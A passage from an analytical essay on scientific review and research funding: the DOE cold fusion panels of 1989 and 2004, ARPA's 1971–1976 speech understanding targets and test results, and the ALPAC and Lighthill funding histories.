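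The panel had 23 members, mostly chemists and physicists. Its co-chairmen were John Huizenga, a nuclear chemist at Rochester, and Norman Ramsey, a Harvard physicist who won a Nobel Prize shortly before the study ended. Members attended a workshop in Santa Fe in May and visited six laboratories between 2 June and 9 July, including Pons's laboratory and those of groups at Texas A&M and Stanford that had reported excess heat.

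The panel had a draft by 12 July, three days after the last visit. The Los Angeles Times, in *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*, reported that the draft already advised against any special program, although the advice on funding that Watkins had requested was not due until November.

Some panel members had also taken part in the dispute. Steven Koonin of Caltech had attacked the claims at a meeting of the American Physical Society on 1 May, and Mark Wrighton of MIT led one of the groups that the panel counted as finding no excess heat. The panel had no members from the five groups that had reported positive results in published or submitted papers.

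### The heat

Excess heat is difficult to measure. Part of the electrical energy splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, and in an open cell these gases bubble away and take that energy with them. If *V* is the voltage, *I* the current and *Q* the measured heat output in watts, experimenters calculated the excess as

*Q* − (*V* − 1.527)*I*

This is correct only if all the gas escapes. Any gas that recombines inside the cell releases its energy as heat, which the experimenter mistakes for excess heat.

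A cell running at 4 volts and 1 amp draws 4 watts. The gas it produces should carry away 1.53 watts, leaving 2.47 watts of heat. If a fifth of the gas recombines unnoticed, the cell gives off another 0.31 watts, an apparent excess of about 8 percent of the input. If all of it recombines, the apparent excess is 38 percent. Four of the five positive groups reported excesses of 30 percent or less, so recombination could in principle have accounted for their results. Utah's highest figure, 111 percent, would have needed another explanation. Most experimenters who used closed cells, which are designed to recombine all the gas, found no excess.

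Thirteen groups with published or submitted papers had found no excess heat. One of them, at Britain's Harwell laboratory, had run 11 cells for up to 33 days. The panel also listed 24 groups with unpublished or informal results, 11 of which had seen excess heat or bursts of heat in some cells. In total, 26 groups had found no excess heat and 16 had found some, a closer split than in the papers alone. But a count of laboratories is weak evidence either way, since many of the unpublished results were preliminary.

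The panel gave the failed replications more weight because it could find nothing that distinguished them from the successes. Both kinds of experiment had used palladium from the same suppliers, and some had failed at much higher currents than others had needed to succeed. When groups that had reported heat gave their cells or materials to other laboratories, the heat usually did not reappear. One Texas A&M group that had announced a confirmation in April retracted it during the panel's visit in June. On its visits, the panel never saw a cell that its owners claimed was producing excess heat at the time.

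Some researchers also reported sudden bursts in which cells apparently gave out far more power than they took in. The panel wrote that errors of accuracy or calibration alone could not explain these bursts, and that nobody yet understood them.

### The missing neutrons

The nuclear evidence was much more one-sided. Two deuterium nuclei normally fuse in one of two about equally common ways. One produces a neutron and helium-3 and releases 3.27 million electronvolts. The other produces a proton and tritium and releases 4.03 million. The average is 3.65 million electronvolts, or about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so one watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, which should produce nearly a trillion neutrons.

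Pons and Fleischmann had reported a billion times fewer neutrons than fusion should have produced along with the heat they claimed, and an exchange with physicists at MIT showed that even this signal came from the apparatus. Another group at Utah monitored several cells in Pons's laboratory for 67 hours, detected no neutrons above the natural background, and concluded that no cell could be emitting more than one a second. Steven Jones of Brigham Young University had independently claimed to detect neutrons without heat, but his rate was about a trillion times too low for fusion to produce measurable heat.

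Tritium was harder to dismiss, because John Bockris's group at Texas A&M had found far more of it than electrolysis could account for. Electrolysis concentrates the traces of tritium already in heavy water, which explained most of the other reports. Other researchers at the university then looked for neutrons from similar cells and found fewer than one for every ten billion tritium atoms. Ordinary fusion would have produced equal numbers of neutrons and tritium atoms. Even a process that made only tritium should have produced at least one neutron for every 50,000 tritium nuclei, because some of the nuclei would strike the surrounding deuterium and fuse with it.

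The panel concluded that the known fusion reaction had not made the tritium, but it did not explain what had, and it recommended further investigation. New Energy Times' *1989 DOE Cold Fusion Review Archive*, a partisan collection of the panel's papers, accuses one member, Richard Garwin, of using theory to dismiss an experimental result. The accusation is only partly fair, since the shortage of neutrons was also an experimental result. However, theory is needed to conclude from that shortage that no fusion occurred, and an unknown process might not produce neutrons and tritium in the known ratios.

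Another reason the panel demanded stronger evidence was that the claims conflicted with theory. The panel calculated that a mass of deuterium gas equal to the sun's would produce one fusion a year, and deuterium nuclei are more than twice as far apart in palladium as in a molecule of that gas. For the claims to be true, the fusion rate had to be 40 to 50 powers of ten higher than theory predicted, and nobody knew of a mechanism that could make it so high.

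### Unproved and not disproved

The Board unanimously approved the final report on 8 November 1989. The report called the evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive". Ramsey told Physics Today that the choice of word was deliberate and added, "That's not to say it's untrue."

On the last day of meetings, Ramsey argued for a preamble that left the matter open, and the panel agreed. The panel wrote in the preamble that even the claimants could not produce the effect reliably, so anyone could blame a failed replication on some unknown condition, and that a single short but genuine episode of cold fusion would be revolutionary. It therefore could not say that all the claims had been "convincingly either proved or disproved". In return, the other members insisted on a blunt final conclusion that room-temperature fusion would contradict everything physicists had learned about nuclear reactions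 in half a century.

The panel placed the burden of proof on the claimants, and their evidence fell short. If the panel had instead required critics to show that no cell had ever produced nuclear heat, the critics would also have failed, and the same findings would have supported the verdict that cold fusion remained possible. The panel did write in its summary that some of the observations were "not yet invalidated".

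The panel told Watkins it had found no convincing evidence that the phenomena would lead to a useful source of energy. It advised against special funding, programs or research centres, but was sympathetic to modest support for careful, cooperative experiments within the existing funding system. It said these should include, for example, closed cells, exchanges of materials between laboratories, and measurements of heat and fusion products in the same cell.

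These answers are consistent because a $100 million institute requires much stronger evidence than a grant for one experiment. Newspapers tended to report only the refusal. A July headline in the Los Angeles Times referred to "halting" research, although the draft had allowed for careful work within current programs, and the newspaper summed up the final report as *No to Cold Fusion Funding*.

The Department of Energy itself read the report accurately. Its *Approval of Department's Response to the Energy Research Advisory Board's Report* (1990), a set of internal memos and letters, records both officials' scepticism and the unresolved scientific issues. In March 1990 James Decker, the acting head of the research office, told the Board that he planned no special program but would still consider good proposals through the regular process. In practice this offer meant little. In 2004 Peter Hagelstein,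 a theorist at MIT and a leading proponent of cold fusion, said that funding was almost impossible to get.

### Who should have carried the burden

Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, make the most developed case against the 1989 verdict. They rely on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that scientists should weigh the consequences of being wrong. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to miss few heart attacks, whereas a court tries hard not to convict the innocent. On this view, wrongly dismissing a source of cheap, clean energy would do so much harm that reviewers should have required little evidence to keep the claim under consideration. Messinger, Metzler and Price also think scientists judged the matter too quickly. They acknowledge that they are not detached, since some of them work in the field.

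The National Science Foundation and the Electric Power Research Institute sponsored a second workshop in Washington in October 1989. Its co-chairmen said that artifacts and errors could not explain the effects. One of them, John Appleby, led one of the five groups that had reported positive results. The physicist Edward Teller, who had no such stake, wanted the work to continue for the sake of pure science and thought it far too early to discuss applications. His advice was close to the panel's recommendation of modest support.

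Koonin gave the usual defence of a strict standard in Physics Today's *DOE Warms to Cold Fusion* (2004): "extraordinary claims demand a very high standard of proof". A claim that contradicts a large body of well-tested physics is improbable from the start, so weak evidence should not convince anyone. It is also practical to put the burden on claimants, because only they could show the panel a working cell, and critics could never test every combination of metal, current and impurity.

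The two sides are partly discussing different decisions. Suppose that a test costs *c*, that a real discovery would be worth *B*, and that the test would detect a real effect with probability *q*. The test is worth paying for if the probability *p* that the effect is real satisfies

*p* > *c* / (*qB*)

Suppose cold fusion would be worth $100 billion if it were real, and a test would have an even chance of detecting it. A $1 million experiment is then worthwhile if the chance that cold fusion is real exceeds 1 in 50,000. For a $100 million institute with the same chance of detecting it, the threshold is 1 in 500. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 5,000 should disbelieve the claim, reject the institute and fund the experiment.

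Messinger and colleagues' argument therefore supports modest funding much better than it supports a different verdict on the evidence. If the experiment repeats a method that has already given ambiguous results, *q* may be 1 in 100, and the threshold for the $1 million experiment rises to 1 in 1,000. A large enough *B* would also justify testing almost anything, including perpetual motion, unless reviewers also judge *p*, which depends on the physics. Critics could fairly fault the panel for never discussing the consequences of a mistaken dismissal, but its recommendations were roughly what such a discussion would have produced.

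### The second review

After a 2003 conference on cold fusion, several proponents asked the Department of Energy to review the field again. Randall Hekman, a former judge who ran an energy exploration company, told Physics Today that he knew the Energy Secretary, Spencer Abraham, who was also from Michigan, and that this "opened the door". Decker, by then deputy director of the department's Office of Science, agreed to a review. The department's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004), which uses the proponents' preferred name for the field, describes a very different process from the one used in 1989.

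| | 1989 | 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who asked for the review | The Energy Secretary | Proponents of the research |
| Who selected the evidence | The panel | The proponents, in a paper and six talks |
| Reviewers | 23, who wrote a joint report | 18, who commented separately; officials summarized their comments |
| Time allowed | Just over six months | About a month for nine reviewers by mail, one day of talks for the other nine |
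| Standard of proof in the charge | None stated | Whether the evidence was "sufficiently conclusive" to demonstrate nuclear reactions |
| Excess heat | Not convincingly demonstrated | Reviewers split about evenly |
| Nuclear cause | "Not persuasive" | Two-thirds of those who commented unconvinced, one convinced, the rest somewhat convinced |
| Funding | No special program; modest support for careful experiments | No special program; agencies should consider well-designed proposals |

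The proponents had a stronger case than in 1989. They wrote that they could produce the heat at will under the right conditions, which included loading the palladium with nearly one deuterium atom per palladium atom. They also reported helium-4, which would have been the missing nuclear product, in amounts that matched the heat. But they had detected it in only five of sixteen cells that produced excess heat, at levels close to the background, and some reviewers suspected contamination from the air. Most reviewers, including some who accepted the heat, said that the effects were not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade.

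Before the review, Allen Bard, a chemist who had served on the 1989 panel, told Physics Today that reproducing the old results would not be good enough. He said ten times as much heat, together with an understanding of it, would be interesting, but the proponents had not met that test.

Scientific American's *Back to Square One* reported that Hagelstein disputed the official tally and thought the summary played down the reviewers' optimism. His complaint is worth taking seriously because department officials wrote the summary, although the department did send the proponents the reviewers' comments with the names removed. When asked whether nothing had changed since 1989, Decker said, "I think that may be a fair comment."

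### A check on the claim about framing

Most reviewers in the second review were still unconvinced of a nuclear cause, even though the proponents had had fifteen more years and had chosen and presented their best evidence themselves. Haste, hostile reviewers or a biased choice of evidence therefore probably didn't produce the 1989 verdict. A smaller review between the two reached a similar conclusion. *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*, in the Christian Science Monitor, reported that four American and Canadian scientists had examined the Utah experiments and found evidence of excess heat, but no proof that fusion had caused it. These reviews are evidence against the view that framing usually decides a verdict.

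The cold fusion reviews are weaker evidence than they seem that the standard of proof decided whether research survived. All three put the burden of proof on the claimants, so their agreement cannot show what a different burden would have done. The 2004 reviewers' answers do suggest that the standard mattered, because the same people answered differently when the questions set different standards. About half accepted that the cells produced excess heat, only one thought the evidence for nuclear reactions was conclusive, and nearly all thought some further experiments deserved consideration.

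The second reason is that the reviews were not independent. Messinger and colleagues quote the Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who described cold fusion in 1994 as "a pariah field". Its papers almost never appeared in refereed journals, and its members rarely criticized one another for fear of helping their opponents. The 2004 reviewers complained of poor documentation and outdated detectors, both to be expected in a field without money or outside critics. The 1989 verdict may have helped weaken the evidence available in 2004.

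A well-funded search by outsiders is a better test of that objection. In 2019 researchers from four academic laboratories and Google reported on a multi-year investigation involving about thirty people. According to the University of Maryland's *Scientists Revisit the Cold Case of Cold Fusion*, they found no evidence of the effect but learned useful things about how metals absorb hydrogen. Their null result cannot rule out the effect under untested conditions, but lack of money and expertise cannot explain it.

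### Paying for an answer

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), the part of the department that funds risky energy technology, tried another approach at its workshop in October 2021. There, Greco's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021) used both reviews as a guide to better experiments. She recommended closed cells, consistent materials and operating conditions, and clear reporting of methods. She also noted that the 1989 panel had based its conclusions on what physicists knew about hot fusion.

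ARPA-E's *Exploratory Topics* (2022) offered about $10 million for five to eight projects lasting up to thirty months. The announcement (reposted by Nucleation Capital, 2023) called for teams to test specific hypotheses instead of only repeating old experiments, and to aim for evidence that leading journals would publish. This dealt with the problem in Ramsey's preamble, that a failed replication proves little if the conditions for success are unknown. If a hypothesis names those conditions, experiments can show that it is wrong.

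In February 2023 the agency chose eight teams. Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023) reported that the agency wanted to "break the stalemate". Its director, Evelyn Wang, said in the Department of Energy's announcement that the teams would ask whether the area showed promise or whether they could "conclusively show that it does not". Neither side carried the burden of proof, since the agency would count either answer as a success. Some of the money went to detection, which reviewers had found inadequate. ARPA-E (2025) lists $1.15 million for Texas Tech University, partly to look for nuclear products for the other teams.

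No public result from the eight projects had settled the question by late 2026. The clearest recent advances have come from experiments that fire deuterium at metal, where physicists already expect some fusion. Curtis Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia, which had worked on the Google project, reported in *Nature* in 2025 that loading a palladium target electrochemically with extra deuterium raised the fusion rate by 15 percent. Ball explains in *Has the case for fusion gone cold?* that the extra deuterium makes collisions more likely, and that the result does not support the 1989 claims.

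Feldman (2026), in *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*, describes another experiment suggesting that the material around deuterium affects how it fuses. The 2004 reviewers had recommended searching for fusion in thin deuterium-loaded foils, and even some sceptics among them thought such work could reach a clear conclusion.

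## Setting the pass mark in advance: the US speech understanding program

The cold fusion panels had to decide how much proof was enough after the claims were already in the newspapers. By contrast, the sponsor and researchers of the US speech understanding program agreed in 1971 on what would count as success, before the work began. They tested the results five years later.

### Pierce's letter

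In October 1969 John Pierce, who had chaired the committee on machine translation, published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He wrote that the field was "attractive to money", much like schemes for turning water into gasoline, and that most people in it behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" (quoted in KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*).

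Pierce also argued that people hear only a little of what others say and guess the rest, according to Furui (2015) in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, an article named after the letter. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow a conversation that fluent foreigners cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language before it could recognize speech in general.

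His charge about evidence was harder to answer. Researchers had spent a lot of money, he wrote, without gaining any basic, clear and certain knowledge, and what they called experiments were only experiences. A laboratory could show a program recognizing particular words from a particular speaker, but nobody could tell from this how well it would recognize other words or other people. Even some of the field's defenders conceded that its results were often obscure. The best programs of 1969 recognized about 100 words with 95 percent accuracy, and the same defenders thought this was not yet good enough to be useful.

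Pierce was a senior figure at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and Furui writes that his view stopped speech recognition research there for several years.

### Bargaining over the targets

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) still wanted a machine that people could talk to. It asked a study group under the artificial intelligence pioneer Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) whether one was feasible. William Woods of the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) belonged to the group, and his account appears in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). Woods said ARPA presented "an enormous list of requirements". After a couple of days, the group answered that it could not meet them, but that the risk would be worthwhile with five years and a reasonable set of objectives.

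| | What ARPA first asked for | What the group accepted in May 1971 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 1,000 words, slightly selected |
| Sound | Telephone quality | A good microphone in a quiet room |
| Speakers | Any number | Many cooperative speakers of General American English |
| Speed | Real time | A few times real time |
| Deadline | 1973 | 1976 |

The group also required systems to handle continuous speech, without pauses between words, and to keep the semantic error rate below 10 percent. A semantic error is a sentence that the machine misunderstands, so that it would carry out the wrong request. Mishearing "the" as "a" does not count if the machine still understands the request correctly. The group allowed each system a narrow task, a "highly artificial syntax" and some tuning to each speaker, and judged that the plan had a moderate chance of success.

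Some of the people who set the pass mark later competed to meet it. Newell and Raj Reddy worked at CMU and Woods at BBN, and both institutions won contracts. They knew better than any official what was feasible, but they also had a reason to choose a mark they could reach. To their credit, they refused the three-year plan, which would have brought in money sooner.

The artificial syntax also had a scientific purpose, which came close to conceding Pierce's point about guessing. Early in the program, researchers tried to read sentences from spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in a sound. Woods said that they got about 25 percent of the individual sounds wrong, even though they could list several possibilities. When they then used a computer to look up words that fitted their partial readings, and chose the combinations that made sense, they identified 96 percent of the words.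 Knowledge of the language could make up for what was missing from the sound, at least when a person applied it, and the contractors set out to build that knowledge into programs.

### The test in September 1976

ARPA spent about $15 million over the five years, according to Lea's *Contributions of Speech Science to the Technology of Man-Machine Voice Interactions*. CMU finished two systems, Harpy and Hearsay-II. BBN built one called HWIM, for "Hear What I Mean", and the System Development Corporation (SDC) built another with help from the Stanford Research Institute. The branching factor in the table is the average number of words a system's grammar allows next at any point in a sentence. The speed target works out to about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.

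| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Not specified | "Many" | Not specified | Below 10% | About 300 |
| Harpy (CMU) | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (CMU) | 22 | 1 | 33, or 46 with a looser grammar | 9%, or 26% with the looser grammar | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
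| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy passed, easily beating the targets for error rate and speed. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, called the program one of the few five-year predictions in artificial intelligence to come true "on time and within budget". He led the winning team, but the measured results support his claim.

Hearsay-II seems to have narrowly passed with its simpler grammar. Its 9 percent error rate came from two mistakes in 22 sentences, and a third would have put it over the 10 percent limit. A system that misunderstood 15 percent of sentences on average would make two or fewer mistakes in such a test about one time in three. Reddy later gave Hearsay-II an error rate of 16 percent with the simple grammar, on about 100 sentences that his team had already used in developing it. Harpy made about nine mistakes in 184 sentences, which is much firmer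 evidence, because a system with a true error rate of 10 percent would do that well only about one time in a hundred.

The study group had set a limit on errors without saying how many sentences a fair test needed. It also called for "many" speakers without giving a number, and Harpy's five met that requirement only on a generous reading.

### What the targets left open

The largest gap was in the difficulty of the language. With a branching factor of 33, a machine with a 1,000-word vocabulary picks each word from about 33 candidates. The choices multiply with every word, as in Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. Sentences in the Hearsay-II test averaged seven words, and a branching factor of 33 allows about 43 billion sentences of that length. BBN's branching factor of 196 allows about 11 quadrillion, or 260,000 times as many, and each extra possibility is another sentence that the machine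 can mistake for the right one.

Harpy's design took full advantage of the smaller number. Before anyone spoke, a program joined the pronunciations of all the words, in every order the grammar allowed, into a single network of 15,000 points. This took 13 hours of computing. To recognize a sentence, Harpy moved through the network from left to right, comparing the sound with each point it could have reached. It dropped any path that scored much worse than the best one so far, so it typically examined only about 3 percent of the network. This technique, beam search, was fast and seldom threw away the right answer. But Harpy could recognize only sentences that its grammar allowed.

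The Hearsay-II team measured how much the grammar mattered by running 34 sentences under different conditions. With a 250-word vocabulary and the tightest grammar, the system misunderstood two sentences. It misunderstood four when the vocabulary was increased to 1,011 words, and seven when the vocabulary stayed at 250 words but the grammar was loosened. The grammar therefore affected the result more than vocabulary size did, but ARPA's target specified a vocabulary size and gave no number for the grammar.

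Each institution also chose its own task. CMU's systems answered requests for documents, BBN's helped to plan travel, and SDC's retrieved data. The grammar for BBN's system, HWIM, had nearly six times the branching factor of Harpy's, and nobody knows how either system would have done with the other's grammar. Only Harpy and Hearsay-II faced the same task, and Harpy was more accurate and faster. Its method was clearly good, but the gap between Harpy's 5 percent error rate and HWIM's 56 percent reflects both the quality of the programs and the difficulty of their grammars, and there was no agreed way to separate the two.

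The speed target also had a loophole. "A few times real time" assumed a computer running 100 million instructions a second. CMU's machine ran about a third of a million, so Harpy took 80 times as long to process a sentence as the speaker took to say it. A three-second request needed four minutes of computing and cost about $5. Harpy still met the target, because it used only a tenth of the instructions allowed.

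Harpy met the targets CMU was given, and CMU concealed nothing, because the targets had included an artificial syntax from the start. But meeting them could not show ARPA whether the method would work with a grammar loose enough for an officer to use without learning what he was allowed to say.

A researcher who wanted to report difficulty in 1976 would have found that even the branching factor was ambiguous. Hearsay-II's builders put it at 10 when they averaged over the whole grammar, and at 40 when they followed the sentences in the test. The program's final comparison gave 33 for the same task. In 1983 a group at IBM, which had worked on speech without ARPA's money, proposed a better measure. KubeDojo quotes its judgment that vocabulary size alone was "practically useless as a measure of difficulty". The IBM researchers used perplexity instead:

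perplexity = 2ᴴ, where *H* = −(1/*n*) log₂ *P*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ)

Here *P* is the probability that the grammar, or any other model of the language, assigns to the *n* words of the test. If 33 words can come next and all are equally likely, the perplexity is 33. If one of them comes up half the time and the other 32 share the rest equally, the branching factor is still 33, but the perplexity falls to about 11 because the next word is easier to predict.

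### Why no second program followed

ARPA did not fund a direct successor. It had known since 1971 that the machine would understand only sentences built in a prescribed way, and it was still paying the teams to compete in 1976. These facts contradict a popular account in which the agency felt cheated when it discovered the restriction and cancelled the work in 1974. Some officials may well have been disappointed still.

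The minutes of the November 1975 workshop suggest that funding was the problem. ARPA's manager, Major David Carlstrom, told the workshop that funding was "reaching a very strained point" and that the program would end in another year. He was "deeply concerned" about what would happen then, and said ARPA would probably find it hard to keep spending at the same level. He said this ten months before the test, so Harpy's score cannot have caused the shortage. The program also had a fixed term of five years, so its end was more an expiry than a cancellation.

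Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, blames Pierce's two attacks for a funding winter. Pierce's letter may have made officials wary, but it came out before ARPA committed its $15 million, so it cannot by itself explain what happened in 1976. The winter also did not affect everyone. *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977) contains the proceedings of a military and NASA meeting held that December. Commander Curran told the meeting that government and industry funding for voice technology was rising despite the end of ARPA's program. The money was moving from basic research to development, and companies were selling recognizers for narrow uses.

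Carlstrom's warning is the best evidence, because it has a date and he had no reason yet to excuse a decision. ARPA had not given up on the field either. In July 1977 it joined the armed services in paying for a review of the whole program. Lea, who worked on the review, asked each team what it would do with one more year or with five.

### One test for every laboratory

The study group had already recognized that separate tasks would make results hard to compare. It wanted claims tested on "publicly available high quality data of known structure", and during the program one contractor looked into giving every system a common task. But in 1976 the teams still used their own tasks.

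DARPA returned to speech in the mid-1980s under Charles Wayne, a program manager who made testing central to the program. Lee Baumann, who had put together the 1975 workshop, edited the papers from a February 1986 DARPA meeting as *Speech Recognition* (Baumann, 1986). The best-known early task, Resource Management, consisted of questions about naval ships in a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) gives examples, including one that begins "Show locations and C-ratings for all deployed subs".

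Every laboratory received the same recordings to develop its system. The National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory with no recognizer of its own in the contest, then sent out new recordings that none of them had heard. The laboratories returned their transcripts by a set date, and a scoring program lined up each transcript with the correct one and counted the mistakes:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

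*S* is the number of words the system replaced with others, *D* the number it missed, *I* the number it inserted and *N* the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "show all subs in port" and the system writes "show old subs port", it has replaced one of the five words and missed another, so its error rate is 40 percent.

Counting word errors instead of misunderstandings made scoring automatic, because nobody had to judge whether a garbled request still meant the same thing. It also gave every mistake equal weight, so dropping "not" from an order counted the same as dropping "the".

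Laboratories working on Resource Management usually reported two scores, one with a simple grammar and one without. The grammar listed which words could follow which and had a perplexity of about 60. Without it, any of the thousand words could come next. By comparing the two scores, readers could see how much of a good score came from the grammar, which nobody could have worked out from ARPA's 1971 targets.

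Church argues that no other sort of program could have won funding at the time, at least in America, because regular testing protected this one from the charge of glamour and deceit. This is plausible because an official who knows nothing about acoustics can see whether the error rate on new recordings is lower than last year's, and can defend the budget with that figure. Laboratories also cannot choose sentences that flatter their systems, because somebody else chooses them. But Church was writing a tribute to Wayne, and there is no way to test whether another sort of program would have been funded. DARPA had also begun its Strategic Computing program in 1983, which put large sums into artificial intelligence and had speech among its aims. Testing probably mattered more for keeping the money coming each year than for restarting it.

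### What a shared score can miss

A test with a deadline and a single score favours the system its builders have polished most. Harpy's design settled early and it needed little computation, so CMU could test and tune it more than any rival. Hearsay-II's team rebuilt much of its system in August 1976, a month before the demonstration. The score was a poor measure of Hearsay-II's value, and a sponsor relying on it alone would have backed Harpy and forgotten Hearsay-II. Hearsay-II's central idea, in which separate programs cooperate by posting guesses on a common "blackboard", spread to work on protein structure, sonar-like signals and planning. Harpy was not the wrong winner, since its beam search also remained in use for a long time.

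A score for a whole system can also hide a weak part. Harpy's grammar compensated for its weak analysis of speech sounds well enough for the system to pass. The main finding Lea reported from his review was a renewed call for better analysis of those sounds.

The same worry came back decades later. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes a test in which the speaker says single words from a vocabulary of 26,000, so the listener gets no help from context. People apparently got only 2.3 percent wrong. Machine error rates had risen as words became less predictable, and the post extends that trend to this task to project an error rate of 90.5 percent. It warns that the projection is "not at all reliable", partly because isolated words are easier to recognize than connected speech. Still, the speech researcher Chin-Hui Lee guessed that machines would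 do strikingly worse than people, and he thought this pointed to a basic flaw in the standard approach. If he was right, years of falling error rates on predictable sentences had given little reason to look for that flaw.

Shared tests thus dealt with Pierce's accusation of deceit better than with his complaint about knowledge. An error rate can show that a system improved without explaining why. Newell's group had valued public data less for "assigning credit" than for helping researchers understand success and failure. A sponsor can gain some of that understanding by asking each team to remove one component at a time and report how the score changes, and by setting aside some money for methods that are not yet expected to win.

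### Writing the difficulty into the mark

The 1971 targets were much better than none, and nobody could change them five years later. But to guide funding well, they also needed to specify how difficult the task had to be. ARPA could have required a semantic error rate below 10 percent on 200 new sentences, spoken by ten people whom the builders had never recorded, in a language with a perplexity of at least 100 on those sentences. Someone outside the competing laboratories would have written the sentences and calculated the perplexity.

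The commissioner should also decide how many mistakes to allow. Twenty mistakes in 200 sentences is 10 percent, but a system with a true error rate of exactly 10 percent would make 20 or fewer more than half the time. If the limit is 12, such a system passes only about one time in thirty, but a system slightly better than the target will often fail. The commissioner has to choose whether it would be worse to pass a system that misses the target or to fail one that meets it. Anyone who sets a pass mark for an AI model has to make the same choice.

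Testing at one level of difficulty is not enough, because errors can rise steeply just beyond it. Hearsay-II's error rate rose from 9 percent to 26 percent when its branching factor rose from 33 to 46. ARPA could have required scores at three levels, the hardest of them close to an untrained officer's speech, and set a pass mark only for the middle one. It could also have stated with the pass mark what it would fund if a system passed, which its own manager did not know ten months before the test.

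## From verdict to budget: how far the reviews decided what survived

The speech understanding program ended even though Harpy had met its targets, so a good result did not secure more money. The belief that a bad review ends a program rests mostly on two cases, machine translation after ALPAC and British artificial intelligence after Lighthill. Funding for both fell in the years around their reviews. Determining whether the reviews caused the declines requires knowing which projects were already closing, what the funders did next, and what happened in places without a review.

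### Machine translation around 1966

Hutchins writes that ALPAC's report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years. But his list of projects shows that several had ended before the report appeared in November 1966.

| Project | What became of it |
| --- | --- |
| University of Washington | Ended in 1962 |
| University of Michigan | Ended in 1962 |
| Georgetown University | Received no funding after 1963 |
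| Harvard University | Ended in 1964 |
| Wayne State University | Continued until 1972 |
| University of Texas | Continued until 1975, then revived in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens |

Washington, Michigan and Georgetown had all lost their projects or their money before ALPAC first met in April 1964. The committee criticized Georgetown by name because its system had needed human editing to produce useful text in 1962. That criticism cannot have ended Georgetown's grant, which the university had already lost. By then Georgetown had also installed working systems at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and at an Italian laboratory of Euratom, the European atomic energy community.

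Here too, the sponsors had doubts before the review. Hutchins (2005) writes in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* that the American agencies had become increasingly concerned about the lack of progress by 1964, when they set up the committee. Their disappointment probably explains both the review and some of the closures.

ALPAC's most repeated figure, that the government had spent some $20 million on machine translation, makes the fall in funding look steeper than it was. Hutchins found in the committee's own appendix that the total included $59,000 for ALPAC itself, $35,033 for conferences, $101,250 for a group in Cambridge, England, and $1,362,200 for the linguist Zellig Harris, whose work had little direct connection with machine translation, or about $1.6 million in all. The rest of his correction is less certain because the armed services had reported $11.9 million without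 naming the recipients. Hutchins infers from other evidence that up to two-thirds of the Air Force's share may have paid for computer equipment. He concludes that American research on machine translation may have received only $12 million to $13 million, or a little over $1 million a year. In his statement at the front of the report, Pierce, the committee's chairman, had asked for at least twice that each year for computational linguistics, so he was not trying to save money on language research.

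ALPAC's main effect was probably to prolong the decline. Sponsors who lose patience with one set of projects often fund another, but American agencies funded very little machine translation research for more than a decade after the report. Hutchins writes that for years an interest in the subject was "something to keep quiet about". In 1984 Margaret King introduced a panel at a computational linguistics conference under the title "When is the next ALPAC report due?" The committee's reputation did more damage than its recommendations, which never told the agencies to stop funding the research.

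The Air Force, whose parent department had helped commission the review, kept using machine translation. Peter Toma had left the Georgetown project in 1962 and built one of the prototypes whose output ALPAC printed as a discouraging sample. The Air Force installed Systran, which grew out of that prototype, in 1970, and the Commission of the European Communities adopted it in 1976 to handle a rapidly growing volume of documents. According to *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990), a former civil servant's look back at Lighthill's forecasts, Systran conveyed the meaning of official papers reasonably well by 1990. Editors still had to correct its output, and it once translated "satellite channel" as *Manche de satellite*, using the French name for the English Channel.

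Research also continued in Canada, France and Germany. In 1976 Montreal University's Meteo system began translating Canadian weather reports, a narrow job with a small vocabulary and a constant need for fast translation. These countries are an imperfect comparison, because ALPAC had great influence in Europe too and Canada, as a bilingual country, had reasons to need translation that the United States did not. But they show that governments could continue the research despite the state of the technology in 1966.

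### Edinburgh after Lighthill

In Britain the dates fit the claim better. Lighthill finished his report in 1972, and it circulated among government departments before the Science Research Council published it in April 1973. Edinburgh's robot project was cancelled in February 1973, according to *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie's 1990 reply to a piece by Lam with the same title. The robot, Freddy, could find the parts of a wooden toy in a heap and put them together. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) dates Freddy's second version to 1973–1976, so some work evidently continued after the cancellation.

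Michie's stronger evidence concerns the Council's formal policy. In June 1972 the Council's Computing Science Committee recommended more support for machine intelligence, and by Michie's account the Council endorsed and published that advice. Lighthill wrote his report for the chairman personally, and Michie says it never went to the Council for a formal decision. So the Council had two conflicting reviews, and its funding followed the one with no formal standing. Michie had lost his project and had reason to emphasize procedure. Even so, without Lighthill's report, anyone who wanted to cut the work would have had to overrule the Council's own committee without expert backing.

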